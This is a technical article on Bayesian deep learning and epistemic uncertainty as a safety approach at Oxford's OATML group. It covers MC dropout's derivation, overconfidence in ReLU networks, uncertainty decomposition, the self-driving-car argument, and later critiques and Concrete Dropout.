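# Bayesian Deep Learning and Epistemic Uncertainty as a Safety Program at Oxford's OATML Group

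## The Oxford group and its case for models that know what they do not know

Bayesian deep learning combines neural networks with probability theory so that a network returns a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. Yarin Gal, one of its pioneers, leads the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML) in the university's Department of Computer Science. He and his colleagues have long presented the subject as a matter of safety. A system that reads medical scans or steers a car will eventually encounter a case unlike anything in its training data, and if it can flag that case, a person or a backup system can deal with it.

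In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of his doctoral thesis, Gal imagined a website that identifies a dog's breed from a photograph. If a user uploads a photograph of a cat, the input is out-of-distribution, meaning it comes from a different source than the training data. The best the site can do is return a breed with a warning that the answer is unreliable. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, as with a badly blurred photograph of a dog, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Many writers call epistemic uncertainty "reducible" and aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible", but Gal avoided those terms because a better measuring instrument can also reduce noise.

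### From Cambridge to Oxford

Gal did his doctorate under Zoubin Ghahramani in the Cambridge machine learning group, funded first by Google and then by Qualcomm. He submitted his thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, in October 2016. Much of it collected results he had already published on estimating uncertainty in networks that engineers already used. His main method was MC dropout, which runs a network several times with units randomly switched off and treats the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. He listed a discussion of AI safety among the new parts of the thesis, so the safety argument developed after the technique.

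After a research fellowship at St Catharine's College, Cambridge, Gal moved to Oxford, and on 30 October 2018 he announced OATML on his University of Oxford page. The group focused on uncertainty in its early years. Its *News* page lists a challenge on uncertainty in brain tumour scans, a 2020 workshop with Google on reliable machine learning, and Bayesian deep learning workshops at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, 2019 and 2021. In 2019 Gal won a Turing AI Fellowship for work on safe and robust AI.

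Gal's interests then widened to include government and language models. He became research director of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and, according to his OATML profile, founded its Safeguards team. He now advises the government's AI Security Institute. In November 2026, OATML's home page listed five postdoctoral researchers and thirteen doctoral students besides Gal, along with associate members. The newest papers listed there deal with landslide forecasts in Nepal, the gaming of AI-assisted peer review, and a way to reject invented passages in long generated texts. Bayesian uncertainty is now one of several research areas at the group, which also does a good deal of work on attacks against language models and agents.

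### The safety argument

Gal's thesis named three settings in which a wrong output could kill people or wreck markets: a physician relying on automated scan analysis, a self-driving car, and the control of critical systems such as power plants or high-frequency trading. He classed these as AI safety problems, though he acknowledged that others using the term mostly worried about agents that learn by trial and error and exploit flaws in their reward. His concern was models that learn from labelled examples and map some input to the wrong output.

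The argument begins with a defect of ordinary classifiers. A network computes a raw score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$, and a final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

In *Introduction* Gal called it a mistake to read the largest of these probabilities as the network's confidence, as people commonly do. He sketched a classifier that assigns probability 1 to a point far from all its training data. Two years later, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that nearly every network of the most common type behaves this way.

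Their proof uses the fact that a ReLU network, one whose units output either zero or their input, divides the input space into finitely many convex regions. Inside each region, every class's raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When almost any input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, the result crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region. From there, each class's score changes at its own constant rate, so the leading class's margin over the others grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes share exactly the same rates, a condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate.

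Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, and Hein and colleagues also ran experiments. They scaled up random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. When they forced the scaled noise back into the allowed pixel range, 99.9% of the images still got more than 95% confidence. The same network was less overconfident on real photographs, but it still averaged 80% confidence on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, compared with 95% on its own test images.

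A system that could detect its own ignorance in such cases could respond in several ways. Gal suggested that a vision component unable to tell sky from vehicle could alert the driver to take the wheel, that a controller in a critical system could pass the input to a human, and that a fast, simple model could pass uncertain cases to a slower, better one. A car could also slow down. When there is time, the system can ask for a label and learn from it. For example, in MIT Technology Review's *Yarin Gal* (2019), Gal described software that asks volunteers to classify only the galaxies it is unsure about. The argument is that a signal exposing confident errors would let systems act more safely, leading to fewer accidents.

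The theorem does not require the signal to be Bayesian. Hein and colleagues instead trained the network to give every class equal probability on noise images and on the nearby variants where an optimiser found it most confident. This lowered its confidence on noise and on house numbers, where mean confidence fell from 80% to 26%, without increasing test error. Mean confidence stayed at 76% on photographs from the CIFAR-100 set, which show other kinds of object but resemble the training images.

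*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) took another approach, adding an extra class to the network and proving that this class outweighs the original ones as inputs move far from the data. This settles the limiting case but does less to address Rudner and Toner's concern, in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2024), that developers rarely have data representing everything a "none of the above" option must cover. (Tim Rudner is a former OATML student; Helen Toner works on AI policy at Georgetown University.) Their example of a hard case is a classifier that learns from one hospital's eye scans and is then given scans from another hospital's equipment, which are not far from the training data in any obvious sense.

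### Averaging over weights

The Bayesian approach starts from the observation that many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data about equally well. These settings tend to give the same answer on inputs near the training data, but their answers can diverge on inputs far from it, where the data does not constrain them. Such disagreement is evidence that any one setting's answer is arbitrary, so the approach does not try to anticipate odd inputs. Ordinary training keeps only one setting and loses this evidence.

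Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, set out the standard machinery. The modeller chooses a prior, a probability distribution over the weights $W$ before any data come in, often a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data $D$, made up of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, to give the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data have had their say:

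$$p(W \mid X, Y) = \frac{p(Y \mid X, W)\, p(W)}{p(Y \mid X)}$$

To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W)\, p(W \mid D)\, dW$$

Nobody can compute the denominator of Bayes' rule exactly for a neural network, because it is an average over every possible setting of the weights. Practitioners instead use approximate inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution that they can sample from. MC dropout is one such method. Deep ensembles give a similar result with less theory. Practitioners train several networks separately from different random starts, average their predictions, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty.

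The approximation matters for safety. Rudner and Toner write that exact Bayesian inference would guarantee an accurate account of a model's predictive uncertainty, and that any approximation loses this guarantee. Even exact inference would be accurate only relative to the chosen model and prior.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Entropy is the usual measure of how uncertain a set of sampled networks or an ensemble is. It is defined as $H[p] = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and an even split between two classes has an entropy of $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

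Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and measures total uncertainty. It divides exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H[p(y \mid x, D)]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{I[y, W \mid x, D]}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(W \mid D)}\big[H[p(y \mid x, W)]\big]}_{\text{average member entropy}}$$

The last term is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. Subtracting it from the total leaves the mutual information, the part that exists only because the networks differ. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) proposed it as a rule for choosing which examples to label and named the rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, so the mutual information is also commonly called the BALD score.

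Suppose two networks must decide between two classes.

| Network A | Network B | Averaged prediction | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 80/20 | 60/40 | 70/30 | 0.611 | 0.587 | 0.024 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the top row, both networks give even odds. The averaged prediction is as uncertain as it can be, at 0.69 nats, but the networks agree, so the mutual information is zero. A fair coin or a photograph too blurred for anyone to read produces this pattern. The next row has the same average and the same predictive entropy, but each network is nearly certain and they contradict each other, which leaves about 0.64 nats of mutual information. Two OATML collaborations describe this case similarly. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019),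 which applied the score to telescope images, calls it "confident disagreement". *BatchBALD* (2019) adds that the disagreement matters because the true label at that point would help show which of the model's many possible explanations of the data is right.

Predictive entropy alone could not distinguish those two rows. Researchers usually treat mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty and average member entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, though later critics dispute this. In the 80/20 row, the networks differ by twenty percentage points, yet there is almost no mutual information. Mutual information is high only when the networks are confident in opposing predictions.

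The bottom row shows the dangerous case, in which both networks give 99% to the same class and every measure of uncertainty is low. The measures would be just as low if the picture showed a cat and both networks gave 99% to "beagle", because the formula doesn't include the true answer. Rudner and Toner warned that members of an ensemble can share an error, and that their agreement can then be mistaken for knowledge.

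### The self-driving car

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, by McAllister, Gal and colleagues, is the fullest early statement of the safety case. It was published in 2017, when its authors were all at Cambridge, a year before OATML began. The paper describes a car's software as a pipeline with three stages. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the scene, prediction estimates where other road users will go, and decision chooses how to steer and brake. If perception wrongly outputs "no indicator light" as a plain fact, the later stages have no way to recover. The paper therefore proposes that each stage pass a probability distribution to the next, so that only the final control command is a single definite choice.

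Their example is set at a junction, where an oncoming car intends to turn across the automated car's path. The perception stage fails to detect that the oncoming car is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. In a conventional pipeline, the prediction stage receives the wrong classification and predicts that the other car will go straight on. In the Bayesian pipeline, perception makes the same mistake but also passes on a substantial probability that the indicator is lit. The prediction stage uses this to calculate the probability that the other car will block the road, and the decision stage brakes. The outcome improves without more accurate perception because each stage passes its uncertainty to the next.

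This example illustrates how the system should work. The authors called it hypothetical, and nobody drove the car or simulated it. They knew of no research on how to feed uncertainty into a prediction stage. Passing it along as a set of samples was possible but limited in real time, and finding an efficient representation was an open problem. Existing approximations could understate the uncertainty by assuming too much independence, and the resulting errors might accumulate along the pipeline. The authors also left open whether effort would be better spent on improving the uncertainty estimate or the model itself.

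The argument draws on a real accident in May 2016, when an assisted driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and the driver died. McAllister and colleagues cited it as a case of a perception error carrying over into planning. Kendall and Gal went further, arguing that if the system had assigned high uncertainty to its mistake, it might have been able to make a better decision and "likely avoid disaster". Neither paper measures how much uncertainty a Bayesian version of that car's software would have reported. It is also unclear whether the uncertainty in this case was epistemic or aleatoric. An unfamiliar object in the road is an epistemic problem, but white paint against a glaring sky looks more like ambiguity in the image, and McAllister and colleagues themselves gave an over-exposed image as an example of aleatoric uncertainty.

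In the same paper, Kendall and Gal observed that when training data are plentiful, most epistemic uncertainty disappears and it is more effective to model aleatoric uncertainty. They still saw a role for epistemic uncertainty because aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore useful for safety mostly in rare and strange cases, which are also the hardest to collect for a test.

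### What the evidence has to show

Researchers score uncertainty estimates in a few standard ways, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on another. Calibration measures how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated system gives each of a group of eye scans an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten of them show disease. In selective prediction, the system answers only when its uncertainty is low and passes the other cases to a person. This depends more on how the system ranks cases than on the numbers it gives them. A system that understates all its error rates tenfold is badly calibrated, but it can still refer the right patients to a doctor because the ranking is unchanged.

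The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a score places a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A fairly high AUROC can still allow many errors at a particular threshold. In the experiments of Hein and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's confidence separated its own test images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.85, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

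The safety argument needs three things to be true, and they can fail separately.

The uncertainty estimate has to be faithful, meaning close to the uncertainty that the model and data warrant. Researchers can test this by comparing an approximation that takes little compute with a nearly exact one that takes much more. Faithfulness is not enough for safety, because the posterior itself can be confident and wrong when the model describes the world poorly.

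The uncertainty estimate also has to rise when the system is about to make a serious mistake. Tests often use an easier task instead, such as telling photographs of objects from photographs of digits. Passing such a test can prove little, since the noise-trained network became less confident on house numbers but stayed just as confident on unfamiliar objects.

Finally, acting on the uncertainty estimate has to reduce harm, which depends on the whole system and not only on the network. McAllister and colleagues put the range of a car's laser sensor at about 100 metres and its legal speed at about 30 metres per second, which leaves 3.3 seconds before the car reaches a stationary obstacle at the edge of its view. A warning that hands control to an inattentive passenger has to work within that time. Too much caution is also a failure, and McAllister and colleagues pointed out that a car designed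 only to minimise collisions would never move. A trial of the estimate's benefit should therefore compare the whole system, including the people, with and without the estimate, and count the errors or injuries in each arm as well as the work created by extra referrals.

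## How dropout is turned into an estimate of uncertainty

Engineers introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. During training, each unit stays on with probability $p$ and otherwise outputs zero. The program draws a new random pattern for every example on every pass, so the network cannot depend on any single unit. At test time, engineers normally switch every unit on and multiply the weights by $p$ to keep signals at their average size during training. The same input then always produces the same output.

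In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) argued that turning dropout off at prediction time throws information away. MC dropout keeps that information by leaving dropout on, so that repeated predictions for the same input vary. They interpreted the spread of these predictions as epistemic uncertainty, on the grounds that ordinary dropout training already performs approximate Bayesian inference, whether or not the engineer intended it.

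### The two ingredients

Variational inference turns the search for a posterior into an optimisation problem. One picks a family of simple distributions $q(W)$ over the weights and looks for the member closest to the true posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ puts probability where the posterior has little. Nobody can compute this divergence directly, because it contains the unknown posterior, but the same $q$ also minimises a quantity that leaves the posterior out:

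$$-\int q(W) \log p(Y \mid X, W)\, dW + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big)$$

The data term, which is the integral with its minus sign, gets smaller as networks drawn from $q$ fit the training labels better. The KL term penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The modeller chooses a covariance function $k(x, x')$, which sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. When the task is to predict a number, the posterior has an exact formula, but computing it means inverting a matrix with one row per training example, which takes time that grows with the cube of the dataset's size. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one Gaussian process into the next.

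### The derivation

The full argument is in an appendix that Gal and Ghahramani (2015) released under the same title. It begins with a covariance function built from the units of a neural network, where $\sigma$ is the unit's non-linear function, $w$ its weights and $b$ its bias:

$$k(x, x') = \int p(w)\,p(b)\,\sigma(w^\top x + b)\,\sigma(w^\top x' + b)\,dw\,db$$

The integral averages over infinitely many random units. Replacing it with an average over a finite number of randomly drawn units turns the Gaussian process into a network with one hidden layer and a Gaussian prior on its weights. Stacking the processes adds layers. The unknown function is now represented by unknown weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$, to which variational inference can be applied.

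Everything then depends on the choice of $q$. Gal and Ghahramani defined a random matrix for each layer $i$:

$$W_i = M_i \,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{i,j} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

Here $M_i$ is a matrix of numbers to be learned, and $z_i$ is a list of random values, each 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. Each 0 sets a whole column of the matrix to zero, which has the same effect as switching off the unit that feeds that column. For a layer with two incoming units and $p_i = 0.9$, the distribution covers four matrices: the full $M_i$ with probability 0.81, $M_i$ with one column set to zero with probability 0.09 for each column, and a matrix of zeros with probability 0.01. With 1,024 incoming units, the distribution covers $2^{1024}$ matrices, but the program only has to store $M_i$.

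The data term is a sum over the training examples, and each part of the sum is an average over all these matrices. Gal and Ghahramani estimated each average from a single random draw, which is noisy but correct on average. A dropout program does exactly this in a training pass when it draws one set of matrices and computes the loss on one example.

The KL term is harder to handle because a distribution concentrated on isolated matrices is infinitely far from a smooth prior. The appendix therefore replaces each isolated point with a bell curve so narrow (a standard deviation of about $10^{-33}$) that a computer treats samples from it as the point itself. For wide layers, the KL term is then roughly a large constant plus $\tfrac{1}{2} p_i l^2 \lVert M_i \rVert^2$ for each layer, where $\lVert M_i \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $l$ is the prior's length-scale, which is larger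 when the modeller expects the function to change slowly. The optimiser can ignore the constant because it does not depend on $M_i$. Critics later attacked this treatment of the KL term.

Suppose the labels carry noise with variance $1/\tau$. Dividing everything by $\tau N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, leaves

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert y_n - \hat y_n \rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{p_i l^2}{2 \tau N} \lVert M_i \rVert^2$$

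plus a similar penalty on the biases. This is the standard dropout loss: squared error on a randomly thinned network, plus weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. Engineers write the weight-decay penalty as $\lambda \lVert M_i \rVert^2$ and choose $\lambda$ themselves. Matching the two expressions gives the noise precision that this choice implies:

$$\tau = \frac{p\, l^2}{2 N \lambda}$$

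The derivation does not need the Gaussian process. In *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) put the prior directly on a network's weights, used the same $q$ and arrived at the same loss. This shorter derivation also covers convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and do not necessarily correspond to any Gaussian process.

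### The procedure at test time

One runs the input through the network $T$ times with dropout switched on and records the outputs $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T$. Their mean $\bar y$ is the prediction. The variance of the prediction is the spread of the passes plus the noise:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat y_t^{\,2} - \bar y^{\,2}$$

For a network with $p = 0.9$, $l = 1$, $N = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, $\tau = 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5$ and the noise variance is $1/4.5$, or about 0.22. The outputs below are invented, with five passes for each of two inputs.

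| Input | Outputs of five passes | Mean | Variance of passes | Total variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.1, 2.4, 1.9, 2.6, 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.5, 4.0, −1.2, 3.1, 4.6 | 2.2 | 4.85 | 5.07 | 2.25 |

The prediction is 2.2 in both cases, but the second is far less trustworthy. The spread across the passes represents epistemic uncertainty, and $1/\tau$ represents aleatoric uncertainty.

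The noise term is the less reliable of the two because it comes from the engineer's settings. With ten times as many examples and the same $\lambda$, the formula gives a noise variance of about 2.2, even if the labels are no noisier than before. The formula also assumes a factor of one half in front of the squared error, so a program that omits the half but uses the same $\lambda$ implies a precision of 9 instead of 4.5. In their benchmark tests, Gal and Ghahramani searched for the $\tau$ that worked best on held-out data instead of relying on a default setting.

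For classification, one averages the softmax probabilities over the $T$ passes, with no separate noise term. One can also compute the predictive entropy and the mutual information from the same passes, since each pass is treated as one sampled network.

The uncertainty estimates have no universal scale. Gal and Ghahramani stated that the estimates are not calibrated and can grow just because the data have larger values. A standard deviation of 5 is high for a model whose standard deviations usually range from 0.2 to 2, but low if they usually range from 10 to 15. Gal and Ghahramani suggested ranking the uncertainty of each new case against the model's uncertainty on its training data.

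### The original experiments

Gal and Ghahramani began with about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the record and tested how they extrapolated beyond it. Every network missed the seasonal cycle. Far from the data, ordinary dropout confidently predicted a value that made no sense. MC dropout also made a bad prediction, but its error band widened, much as a Gaussian process's did.

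The widening depended on the type of unit. With ReLU units, the uncertainty kept growing away from the data. With tanh units, whose output levels off, it stayed bounded, and the paper plotted a band of eight standard deviations instead of two to make the uncertainty visible. A safety engineer would want the ReLU behaviour, but the dropout procedure alone does not guarantee it.

Another test, in the paper's appendix, removed segments from a record of solar irradiance and had the models fill them in. Uncertainty rose over the gaps for both methods, but the Gaussian process overestimated it and MC dropout underestimated it. Gal and Ghahramani explained that variational methods underestimate uncertainty unless the true posterior belongs to the chosen family. This bias is a drawback in a warning signal because it makes missed warnings more likely.

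"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" tested classification by training LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the MNIST set of handwritten digits and showing it twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. The network labelled the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Across 100 passes on the images in the middle, the scores for competing digits overlapped, and the softmax probability for a single digit ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The test used only one digit and did not measure how often a wide spread coincided with a mistake.

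The regression benchmarks were more systematic. Gal and Ghahramani took ten datasets and compared MC dropout with an older variational method and with probabilistic backpropagation, a specialised technique for Bayesian networks. They used small networks of 50 hidden units and measured two things: the root-mean-square error (RMSE), and the log-likelihood, which is the log of the probability density that the model gave to the true answer. Needlessly vague predictions lower the log-likelihood, and so do confident misses. These are four of the ten results:

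| Dataset | Examples | RMSE: older variational | RMSE: prob. backprop. | RMSE: MC dropout | Log-lik.: older variational | Log-lik.: prob. backprop. | Log-lik.: MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 506 | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 7.19 | 5.67 | 5.23 | −3.39 | −3.16 | −3.04 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
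| Yacht hydrodynamics | 308 | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |

MC dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets, and a rival had a lower RMSE only on the yacht data. Some margins were small. On Boston housing, the 0.04 advantage in RMSE over probabilistic backpropagation was much smaller than the standard error of 0.19.

A repeat of the Boston test with dropout switched off entirely gave a log-likelihood of −2.59. Most of the gain over the older variational method, which scored −2.90, therefore did not come from dropout. Adding dropout, with units switched off only 5% or 0.5% of the time, raised the log-likelihood from −2.59 to −2.46, a smaller improvement than the headline comparison suggests.

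The last experiment used the uncertainty to guide exploration. A simulated agent with nine "eyes" moved around a two-dimensional world, where it was rewarded for reaching red circles and penalized for touching green ones. The baseline agent mostly took the action that its network rated highest and sometimes acted at random. The dropout agent used Thompson sampling, which picks whichever action looks best to one randomly sampled model, so it needed only a single random pass per decision. After an initial period of random moves, the dropout agent passed an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while the baseline took 175. The dropout agent's advantage did not last, and it stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because it kept sampling, while the baseline had settled into using what it had learned.

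### Letting the network predict its own noise

In the procedure so far, a single $\tau$ covers every input. That suits a laboratory instrument with constant error better than a camera, which can judge the distance to a textured road far more easily than the distance to a blank wall. Kendall and Gal gave the network a second output, the log of the noise variance, $s_i = \log \hat\sigma_i^2$, for each pixel $i$. For an image with $D$ pixels, the training loss becomes

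$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \left( \tfrac{1}{2} e^{-s_i} \lVert y_i - \hat y_i \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} s_i \right)$$

The network learns to predict noise without noise labels. If it misses a pixel's depth by 2 and predicts a noise variance of 1, the loss for that pixel is 2.0. Predicting a variance of 4 reduces the loss to about 1.2. But if the miss is only 0.1, predicting a variance of 4 instead of 1 raises the loss from 0.005 to about 0.69. The network therefore minimizes its loss by predicting high noise where errors tend to be large and low noise elsewhere. Pixels with high predicted noise also count for less in training, which limits the effect of bad labels.

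At test time, each dropout pass now returns both a prediction and a noise variance $\hat\sigma_t^2$, and the average of these variances replaces $1/\tau$ in the formula for total variance. For classification, Kendall and Gal had the network predict how much random noise to add to its raw class scores before the softmax. One reviewer called the basic idea very simple, and noted that methods for each kind of uncertainty already existed but this was the first to handle both (NIPS, 2017).

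Kendall and Gal tested the method on segmentation, where the network labels every pixel of an image, and on estimating depth from a single photograph. They scored segmentation by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover.

| Test | Baseline | With predicted noise | With MC dropout | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid street scenes, IoU (higher is better) | 67.1 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 67.5 |
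| NYUv2 indoor scenes, IoU (higher is better) | 36.5 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| Make3D depth, relative error (lower is better) | 0.167 | 0.149 | 0.162 | 0.149 |
| Make3D depth, RMSE (lower is better) | 3.92 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.08 |

The segmentation gains were under one percentage point and came mostly from the predicted noise. On Make3D, the combined model had a lower relative error than the baseline but a higher RMSE.

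The results more relevant to safety come from tests with less training data and with unfamiliar scenes. When Kendall and Gal trained the depth network on a quarter, a half and then all of Make3D, its average epistemic variance on the test images fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the predicted noise barely changed. When they gave the network trained on all of Make3D indoor photographs from NYUv2, its epistemic variance rose to 4.87, and the predicted noise again stayed about the same. Epistemic variance should rise on unfamiliar scenes, but 4.87 is still lower than the 7.73 that the network trained on a quarter of the data averaged on familiar ones, so an alarm threshold chosen for one network would not work for the other.

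The result was less clear for segmentation. When the network trained on street scenes was used to label indoor photographs, its epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, but its aleatoric measure also more than doubled.

### Why the method spread, and what it costs

With MC dropout, anyone with a network already trained with dropout could leave the dropout on, run the network several times and obtain an error bar, without retraining it or changing its architecture. Competing variational methods with bell-curve distributions doubled the number of parameters and took longer to train. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks the dropout paper first among papers from the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, based on citations in papers and patents, which measure attention rather than how well the error bars work.

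The derivation requires dropout before every weight layer, but engineers building image networks usually placed it only near the end, because using it after convolutions reduced accuracy. Such a network has a distribution over the weights in its last layers and fixed values for the rest, so the spread of its predictions across passes leaves out uncertainty about the earlier layers.

Gal and Ghahramani traced the lost accuracy to the test procedure. With dropout after every layer, LeNet did very badly when tested with the usual scaled-down weights, but the same trained network beat all the alternatives when they averaged 50 random passes. On three published networks for CIFAR-10, averaging 100 passes lowered the error slightly, in the best case from 7.95% to 7.71%, and about 20 passes were enough for a clear gain. They saw no improvement on ImageNet, a far larger image collection, perhaps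 because so much data already prevents overfitting.

The main drawback is running time, which grows in proportion to the number of passes. Gal and Ghahramani did not regard this as a serious problem, because a graphics processor can run all the passes at once on a batch of copies of the same input. If only the last few layers use dropout, the program can also compute the earlier layers once and repeat only those last few.

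Neither remedy helped much with Kendall and Gal's segmentation network, which had dropout throughout and was too large for many copies to fit in memory. It processed one 640-by-480 image in 150 milliseconds. Fifty passes often made such networks fifty times slower, and at that rate this one would take about 7.5 seconds per image. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 225 metres in that time, more than twice the 100-metre range that McAllister and colleagues gave for the car's laser sensor. Predicting the noise added almost nothing to the running time, but Kendall and Gal left a real-time method for epistemic uncertainty to future research.

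## How close dropout and its rivals come to exact Bayesian inference

Training with dropout approximates the posterior by finding the closest match among distributions that switch units on and off at random. The approximation can be poor because no distribution of this kind resembles the posterior, or because training fails to find one that does. Critics have found evidence of both problems, mostly in cases small enough to compare the approximation with exact inference.

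### More data, same spread

Ian Osband argued in a 2016 workshop paper that with a fixed dropout rate, the spread of predictions across dropout passes need not shrink as training data grows. Epistemic uncertainty is by definition the part that more data can reduce, so on this view MC dropout measures something else. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2021) corrected and extended his derivation.

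Suppose that $K$ units feed a single output, each with the same weight $w$ and each on with probability $p$. The output $f$ is $w$ times the number of units that happen to be on, so its mean is $wKp$ and its variance is $w^2Kp(1-p)$. Training picks the $w$ that minimises the expected squared distance to the labels, whose average is $\bar y$. The result is

$$w = \frac{\bar y}{Kp - p + 1}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(f) = \frac{Kp(1-p)\,\bar y^{\,2}}{(Kp - p + 1)^2}$$

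The dropout variance doesn't depend on the number of labels or their scatter. For 500 units, a dropout rate of one half and labels averaging 10, the formula gives 0.199. Verdoja and Kyrki trained this network twice on 3,200 labels, first with a standard deviation of 1 and then with a standard deviation of 10, and measured variances of 0.214 and 0.249. With a vague prior, the exact posterior variance for the mean of those labels would be about 0.0003 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. The dropout variance was too large in both cases and changed little between them, while the exact variance would rise a hundredfold. The formula also makes the error bar proportional to the size of the prediction, so labels averaging 20 would double it.

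The spread can still shrink with more data. In Kendall and Gal's depth network, it fell by more than half as the training set grew fourfold. But a network with a fixed dropout rate can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, which must also fit the data, so the resulting spread is not guaranteed to match the evidence.

Gal replied by letting the dropout rate change. In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his thesis, he showed that for linear regression the best rate falls to zero as the data grow without limit, and the approximate posterior then shrinks to a point, as it should. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) turned this idea into a training method and thanked Osband for discussions that led to it.

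Let $r = 1 - p$ be the dropout rate. For a layer with $K$ inputs, the KL term in the training objective is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, l^2 (1-r) \lVert M \rVert^2 - K\,H(r), \qquad H(r) = -r\log r - (1-r)\log(1-r)$$

The original derivation could ignore $H(r)$ because it is constant when the dropout rate is fixed. When the rate is learned, this term pushes it towards 0.5, where $H$ is largest, and the effect is stronger in wider layers. The data term pushes the rate towards zero because dropping units worsens the fit, and this effect grows with the number of training examples.

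Gradient descent cannot adjust the rate of an on/off switch, since a tiny change in $r$ either flips the switch or does nothing. Gal and colleagues therefore used a soft switch, with $u$ a random number between 0 and 1 and $t$ a small constant such as 0.1:

$$z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the program multiplies the unit's output by $1 - z$. At $r = 0.2$, a draw of $u = 0.5$ gives $z \approx 0.000001$ and the unit stays on, while $u = 0.9$ gives $z \approx 0.9997$ and the unit is effectively off. Because $z$ changes smoothly with $r$, training can adjust the rate along with the network's weights.

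On points scattered around a straight line, the epistemic uncertainty fell as the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, and the estimated noise approached its true value. The learned dropout rates started near 0.5 and ended between 0.2 and 0.4. In a simulated task of balancing a pendulum on a cart, the learned rate fell as the agent collected more episodes, and the agent earned as much reward as it did with a hand-picked rate. On the CamVid street scenes, the model with a learned rate scored 67.4 IoU and was better calibrated than the model with a hand-tuned rate, which scored 67.2.

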